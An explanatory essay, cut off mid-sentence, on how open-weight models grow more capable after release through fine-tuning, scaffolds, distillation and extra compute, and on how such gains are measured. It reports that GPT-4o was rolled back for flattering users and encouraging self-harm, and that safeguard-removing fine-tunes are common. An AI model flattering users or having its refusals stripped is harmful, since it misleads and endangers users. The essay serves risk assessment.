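# How Open-Weight AI Models Become More Capable After Release

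## How a released model can become more capable

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed or hosted model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, puts open models less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

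Developers often test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish it, but the results only describe the model at that time. After release, other people train it further, connect it to tools, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and the model can then do things that it could not do in the developer's tests.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions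 of US dollars, but anyone who downloads the finished weights starts with the trained model for free.

A typical release contains the weights and the code needed to run them, but usually not the training code or a proper account of the training data. For this reason, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source". The download may come with a licence, but the licence does little to restrict how people use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use of its models, but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

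People can change a model's weights without the original training data. Miller and colleagues examined 258 research papers from 2019 to 2024 that required access to weights. In those papers, researchers fine-tuned models for particular jobs, continued the original training on new text, compressed models, merged them and studied their internal workings. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Most of the open models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics processor or a modest cluster. The largest current models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

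### No recall and no universal patch

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it after release, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, having learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and customers regained access on 1 July. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall, but the recall worked, and every customer who returned got the patched version because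 no other version was available.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies were soon all over the internet, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. By contrast, OpenAI was able to roll back an update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are out, it can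 neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

Taking down the official copy still slows a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Bengio and colleagues think it also puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, though motivated people find a copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out, cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw has every reason to keep the old file. Anyone who keeps that file can also apply training methods invented years later.

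### One bug, four routes

An invented example shows how a model can do more with the same weights. A small company maintains billing software with 300 files. Customers complain that invoices dated 31 January sometimes appear in the wrong month's total. The fault is in a date-handling function, in a different file from the invoice code, and the project has automatic tests that would show whether a repair works. The company downloads an open-weight model (the base model, before anyone modifies it) and pastes in the complaint and the invoice file. The model writes a neat correction to the invoice code, but the correction is wrong because the model never received the file containing the faulty function.

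The company could fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train its existing weights on a comparatively small amount of data or practice. One form of fine-tuning uses worked examples, in this case a few thousand old bug reports paired with their fixes. In another form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts fixes, the tests run, and training strengthens the behavior that led to passing tests. After fine-tuning, the model more often identifies a shared date function as a possible cause of a bug and asks to see its code.

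If the company has few good examples of its own, it can pay for a stronger model to solve thousands of similar bugs and write out its reasoning, then train the base model on the results. This is called distillation, with the stronger model known as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. DeepSeek used it to fine-tune other models on R1's written reasoning. A model released this year can also learn from a teacher that appears next year.

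A third option is for the company to leave the weights unchanged and wrap the model in a scaffold (or harness), software that lets it search the files, edit them, run the tests and read the error messages in a loop. The model can now search for the date function, and it finds it. Its first repair fails a test, the scaffold feeds the error message back to the model, and the second repair passes.

Finally, the company can use more computation to produce each answer, known as inference-time compute. Some models write out long intermediate reasoning before answering, and allowing more of it often helps on hard problems. A cruder method is to run the model 20 times and keep whichever repair passes the tests. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 20 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The real figure would probably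 be lower, because a model that misreads the complaint once will often misread it the same way again. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts as pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. This method also requires a way to pick out the right answer. Tests can do this for software, but many other kinds of work have no check that is as easy to run.

These techniques, collectively called post-training enhancements, can be freely combined. For example, the company can run its fine-tuned model inside the scaffold and let it try 20 times. Much of what outsiders do to a released model continues what its developer was already doing. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability improvements at the leading developers have come increasingly from training after the initial phase and from computation at the time of use.

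Whether the company has taught the model anything new is a separate matter. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and creation as expanding what it can reach. Learning from examples and reinforcement learning can each do either, but training that moves the model only a little from where it began is, according to the paper, likely to be mostly elicitation. An example of elicitation is a model that found the right repair for a bug once in 50 tries before fine-tuning and finds it half the time afterwards. It would be creation if the bug involved a date library that came out after the model's original training, and fine-tuning supplied the manual. The boundary is imprecise because what a model "could already reach" depends on how many tries one counts.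 The distinction still matters for safety testing, because a patient tester could have found the elicited skill before release but could not have found knowledge from a manual that hadn't been written yet.

### Willing, able and cheap

A modified model may have become more willing, more able, or cheaper to run, and each change requires different evidence. People often describe such a model as "more dangerous" without saying which of these changed.

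The first change is in a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Developers train their models to decline these requests, but people with access to the weights can remove this behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls refusal training "often easily reversible" under those conditions, and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Suppose somebody asks for code to exploit a security hole in billing software. The original model declines and the modified version complies. That person now has code they did not have before, so the risk has changed. However, the modification adds no knowledge of software, so if the original model could not have written the exploit, the modified version will write a bad one.

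Removing refusals therefore doesn't make a model more capable, although it can appear to on a test that scores every refusal as a failure. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate a model's "safety gap" before they begin training it, meaning the difference between its dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, as one would expect if larger models have more capabilities that their refusals block.

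The four routes in the billing example raise a model's ability, whereas quantizing a model makes it cheaper to deploy. Quantizing means storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. It does not improve any single answer and may make some slightly worse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists quantizing among the things that outsiders can do with downloaded weights.

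A low price can make a model more capable by letting users run it more times. In 2026 the UK institute compared the cost of running models through a simulated network attack, with 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost roughly $85 a run, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19 at advertised prices, so one Opus 4.5 run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. It is less clear how much the extra runs would help. On the institute's main network, V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was itself behind the frontier, and more runs don't help if a model gets stuck at the same step every time.

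### As-released and effective capability

As-released capability is what a model can do in the form and setting that its developer tested and published. Effective capability is the most that a given actor can get from the weights at a given date, with the training, tools and computation then available. In symbols, let M(a, t) be the set of modified versions and set-ups that actor a can put together by date t, and let P(m) be the performance of set-up m on the task of interest. Then

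effective capability E(a, t) = the largest P(m) for any m in M(a, t),

while as-released capability is P(m₀), the score of the one set-up m₀ that the developer tested.

For most capable actors, E is at least as large as P(m₀), because they can copy the developer's set-up. But an actor with a laptop may be unable to run the full model and so get less out of it than the developer did. E is unlikely to fall over time, because copies of the weights persist and public methods accumulate, giving actors more options.

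A model's capability depends on who uses it in a more complicated way. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who use existing software as it is; skilled developers working on a single machine; professional teams that can retrain a whole model and build agents around it; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a model developer's. One group can benefit from another's work, because a professional team can publish its improved model for ordinary users to download. On release day, the owner of the billing company asks the model about the bug in a chat window and gets a wrong answer. Six months later, someone shares a fine-tuned version and a free scaffold, and the same owner, with no new skills, leaves the program running overnight and finds the bug fixed.

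Bengio and colleagues list other welcome results like this one, such as models adapted to minority languages or to medical note-taking, but hazardous abilities can grow in the same way. A release test measures P(m₀), but the harm depends on E. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for improvements after release that go well beyond what the first safety evaluation showed. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary tests, in which an evaluator enters questions and scores the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst case. Even a well-equipped evaluator may not measure a model's full capability. The UK AI Security Institute says its cyber tests probably underestimate open models slightly because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Developers can anticipate later improvements by attacking their own model before release, as OpenAI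 did with gpt-oss, but this estimates E for only one strong actor at one date.

Hosted models also improve after release. Customers build scaffolds around them and pay for longer reasoning, and some providers sell fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge can override a hosted model's guardrails too. But the provider can watch how people use the model and rerun its tests when a new scaffold appears. If the results are bad, it can restrict or withdraw the model, which shrinks M(a, t) for all its customers at once. The publisher of an open-weight model has to estimate later gains correctly before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower score at release than a hosted one. How much lower depends on the distance between P(m₀) and E, which the release test does not measure.

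## Measuring a gain in units of training compute

Measuring how far a model's effective capability exceeds its as-released capability requires a unit. Percentage points on a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) work for comparing two set-ups on the same test, but not for comparing gains across tests. Suppose a fine-tune lifts a model from 40% to 50% on school mathematics, and a search tool lifts it from 40% to 50% on general knowledge. Both gains are ten points, but ten points might separate two generations of models on one test and two sizes of the same model on the other. Points within a single test can also be unequal, because the last questions a model learns to answer are often much harder than the first. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does.

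### From points to compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every gain into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Models with more training compute score higher on most tests, so one can ask how much extra compute would have bought the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

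1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. The gain is C′/C.

In an invented family of models, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a programming test. The smallest model was trained with 10^22 operations and scores 40% without a scaffold and 47% with one. To reach 47% without the scaffold, a model would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much training compute, so C′ is about 5 × 10^22 operations and the gain is about 5. On another test, where a tenfold increase adds 20 points, the same 7-point improvement is a gain of only 10^(7/20), or about 2.2.

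Davidson and colleagues made this kind of calculation for an OpenAI experiment on checking mathematical solutions. Training the checker on every step of the reasoning, not just the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. About 200 times more training compute had raised the score by 20 points, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to using roughly 200^(8/20), or 8, times more training compute.

For most techniques they had no such curve and compared two models directly. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is at least 20. It could be higher, because the comparison included no larger model without tools. On question answering,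 the largest model that Toolformer beat had only 7 times its training compute. Tools did not significantly improve translation, so the gain there was about 1.

The "at least" depends on the larger model having used its compute well. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was trained too little for its size. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated their figure for chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. When they repeated the estimate with newer models, they got much lower gains. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so tools may not explain all of the difference between them.

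### What the 2023 survey found

The survey sorts enhancements into five categories: tools, scaffolding, prompting (changing the input text), solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (supplying more or better material for fine-tuning). The table gives some of the estimates from Davidson and colleagues, all for models from 2023 or earlier.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
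|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions (scaffolding) | Over 10 on a programming test | 0 | About 80 |
| A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers (solution choice) | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
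| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (data) | About 5 on science and technical tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| Learning from a stronger teacher model (data) | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions (data) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains are above 5 and many are above 20, while fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, which a mid-sized company can afford. The cheapest fine-tuning in the survey used under 0.01% of the original compute, which for GPT-4 would be less than $5,000. These figures exclude labour, which can cost far more. For the step-by-step checker, people had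 to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

The survey's authors concluded that developers should leave a safety buffer for later improvements.

### Weak points of the measure

Davidson and colleagues took scores from papers that introduced new techniques and ran no experiments of their own. The researchers who wrote those papers had reason to choose benchmarks on which their techniques did well. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together indicate the typical size of a gain.

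Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything. A gain of 20 on a mathematics test therefore doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. InstructGPT's factor of 3,900 comes from people's preferences between responses, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy.

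A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly improves scores on the test. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to a few scores on a hard mathematics benchmark. They estimated a gain of 1.2 million from fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, and they remark that some of their estimates seem implausibly high. For some tasks the ratio is meaningless, because no amount of training compute lets a model book a flight without an internet connection. This is a serious gap when assessing the risks of agents, because scaffolds often make whole kinds of task possible for the first time.

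The combined effect of several enhancements is also unclear. Multiplying Toolformer's 20 by the verifier's 26 would give 520, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques serve the same task. They could follow the successive additions in one case, DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a version with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, although three of the six additions slightly lowered it.

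In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained very small language models with and without a set of improvements to the original training process. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gains also varied with scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers raised the performance that both had to reach. These are changes to initial training, so the numbers don't carry over to fine-tuning or scaffolds. But the results show that a gain measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one, and that multiplying gains can overstate the total.

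### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, published an experiment that followed GPT-4 through successive improvements. OpenAI had given METR access to the version of the model from before any post-training. METR assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser.

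In a simple scaffold that could run commands, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%, an improvement of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then wrote better prompts, supplied tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%. That 8-point improvement was not statistically significant, as each score had a margin of error of about 6 points.

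METR compares the 26-point gain from OpenAI's post-training to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. By this very crude conversion, OpenAI's post-training was equivalent to increasing training compute about tenfold, and METR's additions were equivalent to roughly doubling it.

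The difference probably arises because a raw model only continues text. It doesn't reliably follow instructions or use the command format a scaffold requires, so it fails at tasks whose individual steps it could manage. Competent post-training fixes this for almost every task at once, and the failures that remain are more specific. If this holds generally, others can make larger and easier gains when a developer releases only a raw model than when it releases a well-trained assistant.

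METR called its results inconclusive and expected substantial room for improvement. Its estimates may be too high because it partly chose tasks on which agents of that period had some success, which exaggerates the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so that model's 5% may be unfairly low. The estimates may also be too low, because the tasks did not concentrate on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less and left more to gain. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations, and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed only training on examples. That last limitation matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights has the full access that METR lacked.

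A later test of scaffolds gave a similar result to the first. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models. It measures time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Because the test compared working agents with each other, it provides little evidence about the gain from having a scaffold at all.

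### SaferAI's forecast

A publisher of open weights would most like to know how fast a fixed model improves as new enhancements appear. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative AI risk assessment. They listed 19 enhancements by date, most from the Davidson survey, and calculated how the total compute-equivalent gain had grown since 2020.

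The researchers had to guess at nearly every stage of the calculation. They first reduced each gain to a value for an "average task". For instance, they credited web browsing with a gain of 20 on question answering, counted question answering as two fifths of what mattered, and entered 8. For chain of thought, they had figures above 9 from the original paper and around 1.5 from later models, and settled on 3.

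They then had to decide how well the techniques combine. Within a category, they raised each new gain to a power between 0 and 1 that expressed how much it added to the earlier ones. A text-retrieval system with a gain of 2 got a power of 0.2, so it lifted the total for tools only from 8 to about 9. Across the five categories, with totals sorted from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, they used

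total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13 (approximately).

On the resulting trend, the enhancements available for a model become worth about ten times more training compute every year. The constant 0.6 was a judgement. Using 0.3 instead lowers the rate to about 4 times a year, and using 0.8 raises it to about 40 times. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

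Lifland and colleagues' category totals for late 2023 give a combined gain of about 45,000 under this formula. Yet they consider it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they put the ceiling for that case below 10,000. The underlying data also come from many different models, some larger and more responsive to enhancement than others, while the forecast concerns a single fixed model. They recommend experiments on fixed models, and would rather track performance on dangerous tasks directly than convert it into compute.

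### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI applied the compute-equivalent gain to a newer technique in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve of score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for other pairs of models and for two mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

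Epoch AI had to guess which models the reasoning versions came from and could not fully separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each contributed roughly half. But the gain was broader than most of those in the 2023 survey, with only about 10% of the benchmarks showing essentially no improvement.

This result limits what one can conclude from METR's experiment. METR's extra work added little once a model had been through OpenAI's full post-training. GPT-4o had also been through it, yet a new method still produced a gain of about ten times. Diminishing returns on known techniques therefore don't rule out large gains from new ones.

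Developers disagree about how much weight to give later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from the initial training on text. He proposes comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of that training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic that pretraining loss does not reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

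The figures Anthropic published with the reply, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support Kaplan on this point. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss and scores only 137. Pachocki could still be right that reinforcement learning is mostly elicitation, but later training took o1 and o3 past a model with lower pretraining loss.

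Such an index measures a gain without converting it into compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built one by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. The index assumes nothing about how capability grows with compute, so it avoids the absurd ratios that appear where compute stops helping, but Lewis's objection about unequal steps still applies. The reasoning gains measured so far came from OpenAI and Anthropic improving their own models, with staff, data and computing power that few people who download a model can match.

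## How community fine-tunes compare with the models they start from

Outsiders mostly improve a released model by fine-tuning it and sharing the result. The repository Hugging Face hosts over two million models, many of them community fine-tunes, meaning versions modified by someone other than the original developer. Less than 0.15% of models account for more than 95% of downloads, according to the project page for *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026). Users may have already found the best models, or better ones may have gone unnoticed. To find out, the paper tested over 2,000 models.

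### How the study worked

Kahana and colleagues chose four families of models, each descended from one small open-weight model: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger open models have appeared since. They compared each version only with others in the same family. Models in a family have the same size and running cost, so a higher score cannot come from a bigger model.

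In each model family, the study sampled the 300 most popular full fine-tunes and 100 random ones, then did the same for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights loaded on top of the original model. Many uploads failed to download or run, leaving 280 to 650 versions per family.

Kahana and colleagues drew 2,500 questions at random from *RouterBench* (2024), a collection for comparing models across many kinds of task. The questions were split evenly among five tests: school science, ambiguous pronouns, general knowledge, short programs and grade-school mathematics. They ran every version with and without its system prompt (the standing instructions that come with a model) and kept the better score for each test. They cut off answers in mathematics and programming at 512 tokens. A model trained to reason at length often needs many times that, so the study probably missed most of the gains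 from reasoning training.

They call a version a "hidden gem" if it meets three conditions:

- it is outside the top 1% of its family by downloads;
- it is in the top 1% by score on the test in question;
- it scores higher than every one of the most-downloaded 1%.

### The best versions and the typical one

Every model family had at least one gem on every test. The largest gains were in grade-school mathematics, where the best Llama version scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the best official version, and the best Mistral version scored 80.7%, compared with 40.6%. The best Qwen-3B version scored 89.0%, nearly matching the official Qwen-7B model, which is more than twice its size. Gains on the five tests combined were smaller, as the table shows.

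| Family | Versions tested | Average of a random version | Best official version | Best version found | Gain over best official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 3.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 14.0 points |

Picking a version at random gives much worse results than using the official one. In the Qwen-3B family, a random pick scores 12.8 points below the official model on average, while the best version scores 1.6 points above it. Kahana and colleagues describe the vast majority of uploads as low-quality or broken. The official Qwen-7B model ranked about 30th of 650, ahead of roughly 95% of the versions in its family. Mistral's official model ranked about 62nd of 280.

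A fine-tune can score low and still do what its maker wanted. The maker may have wanted better role-play or better Thai, which none of the five tests measures, and training on one narrow kind of text can damage other skills. The sample also over-represents popular uploads, so the average across everything on Hugging Face may be even lower, and the best version in a family may be one that nobody tested.

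*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) found the same pattern with smaller losses. The study tested 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models on 16 benchmarks. Only 25% of the fine-tunes beat the model they started from, and scores fell by 1.1 points on average. The losses were probably smaller because this study compared working fine-tunes with their starting model, whereas Kahana and colleagues included broken uploads and compared with the best official version.

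### Why the best version matters, and who can find it

The average performance of a model's fine-tunes hardly matters for worst-case risk. Bad fine-tunes do not reduce the model's effective capability, however many there are, because nobody has to use them. The best version can also differ from task to task. Someone who wants help with one harmful project only needs a version that is good at that project, even if fine-tuning made its general knowledge worse.

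But a version only adds to what an actor can do if the actor finds it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) calls most public models "effectively lost" because nobody can reliably determine what they do. Kahana and colleagues checked the documentation of their 24 gems, one for each family on each of the five tests and on the combined score. Nineteen had no performance figures and three had figures only for unrelated tasks, so a person searching by description would have had a chance of finding only two.

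Searching by testing works better. Kahana and colleagues gave every version in a family 30 questions, kept the best 100, and then kept narrowing the field as they asked more questions. This took an average of 50 questions per version, and the version they picked ranked between 1.6 and 3.6 on average, depending on the family. For Qwen-3B, that means about 24,000 answers, compared with 1.2 million to test every version in full. A small company could run this search, and so could a safety institute that wanted to know how others had changed a model since its release.

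Someone searching for an improved version needs test questions with known answers. These are freely available for school mathematics and easy to make for programming, where tests can check the result. For hazardous biology, few people have both a good set of questions and the expertise to mark the answers, so an improved version could stay in a repository for years without the people who would misuse it noticing. I would not want to base a release decision on their failure to notice, since only one person needs to find the version and publicise it.

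### How much of a gain could be luck

A score on 2,500 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. At 73% accuracy, its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,500) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 points.

Kahana and colleagues gave every version the same questions, which reduces the error in the difference between two versions' scores because an easy sample raises all the scores together. Only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to this error. If two versions differ in this way on 10% of the questions, the error is about √(0.10 / 2,500), or 0.6 points. If each version had answered its own random sample, the error would be about 1.3 points.

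Picking the highest of many scores biases the result upward. If 100 versions were all exactly as good as the official model and were tested on separate samples, the top one would score about 2.5 standard errors, or 2.2 points, above its true level and would look like an improvement. If they were tested on the same questions, with 10% disagreement, its expected lead over the official model would fall to about 1.1 points. One hundred is a guess at how many versions are good enough to compete, but it is plausible because about 55 versions in the Qwen-3B family scored above the best official one.

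On these assumptions, luck alone could produce the whole 0.8-point gain for Qwen-7B and a good part of the 1.6-point gain for Qwen-3B. The gains for Llama and Mistral are too large for luck to explain. Scores on a single test are noisier because each rests on only about 500 questions, so Qwen-7B's 1.1-point gain in school science means very little. A model can also qualify as a hidden gem by luck, because the definition requires a higher score but not a significantly higher one. The usual remedy is to retest the winners on new questions, but Kahana and colleagues report the same scores they used to choose the winners.

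### Contamination

Fresh questions would also help with contamination, where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Fine-tunes are especially prone to contamination because their makers often train on material close to a well-known benchmark.

The mathematics questions in this study are a problem because most of them must come from data released for training. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, GSM8K, with about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) reports 7,450 GSM8K problems in RouterBench, so more than four fifths of them must come from the training set.

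Kahana and colleagues identify the Llama version behind the headline result of 96.0% only as Nvidia's official fine-tune for mathematics, which is presumably OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. According to *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia made that model by having a much larger Llama model write solutions to the GSM8K training problems, among others, and invent similar problems. Nvidia carefully removed anything that overlapped with the test problems but had no reason to remove the training problems. The model had therefore probably been trained on most of the questions on which it scored 96.0%.

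Nvidia's model card for OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B lists a GSM8K score of 91.7%, against 84.5% for Meta's official version. The 7.2-point gain is a little over half of the 12.8 points in the study. The gain was larger on a harder set of competition problems, where Nvidia's version scored 67.8% and Meta's 51.9%. Nvidia built a dataset of 14 million worked solutions for the model and published the results, so it is hardly a forgotten hobby project.

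The same doubt applies to Mistral's 40-point gain in mathematics, although its best versions also gained 7 to 12 points on each of the other four tests. Official models may be contaminated too, in which case the true gain from fine-tuning could be larger than the measured one. Toshniwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which popular models' scores fell by more than 10% on an unpublished test that closely resembled GSM8K.

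### Reported gains that shrink on retesting

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested a group of fine-tunes whose makers had reported better mathematical reasoning. Many of the original claims rested on AIME 2024, a 30-question American competition where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On tests this small, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times on AIME under the same conditions and averaged the scores.

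Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, an already capable small model, and most of the reported gains disappeared. The three Open-RS models, for which improvements of 10 to 15 points had been reported, scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original. They found only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, robustly better than the original.

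Testing models on AIME 2025 helped check whether they had become too closely fitted to the previous year's competition. LIMR, a fine-tune of a Qwen mathematics model, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from 20.7% for the model it started from. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, slightly below the original model's 8.7%.

Fine-tuning on written reasoning from stronger models held up much better under retesting. OpenThinker, which started from Qwen's official 7-billion-parameter assistant, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, up from the assistant's 12.3%, and 26.0% on AIME 2025, up from 7.3%. Careful retesting therefore removes many of the small community gains but leaves some very large ones, which a safety assessment has to allow for.

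### Merging models

People can also combine existing fine-tunes without any further training. This is called merging, and it works because versions of one ancestor have the same layout of weights. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, one subtracts the original weights from each fine-tune to get the changes that training made, then adds those changes together, usually scaled, on top of the original:

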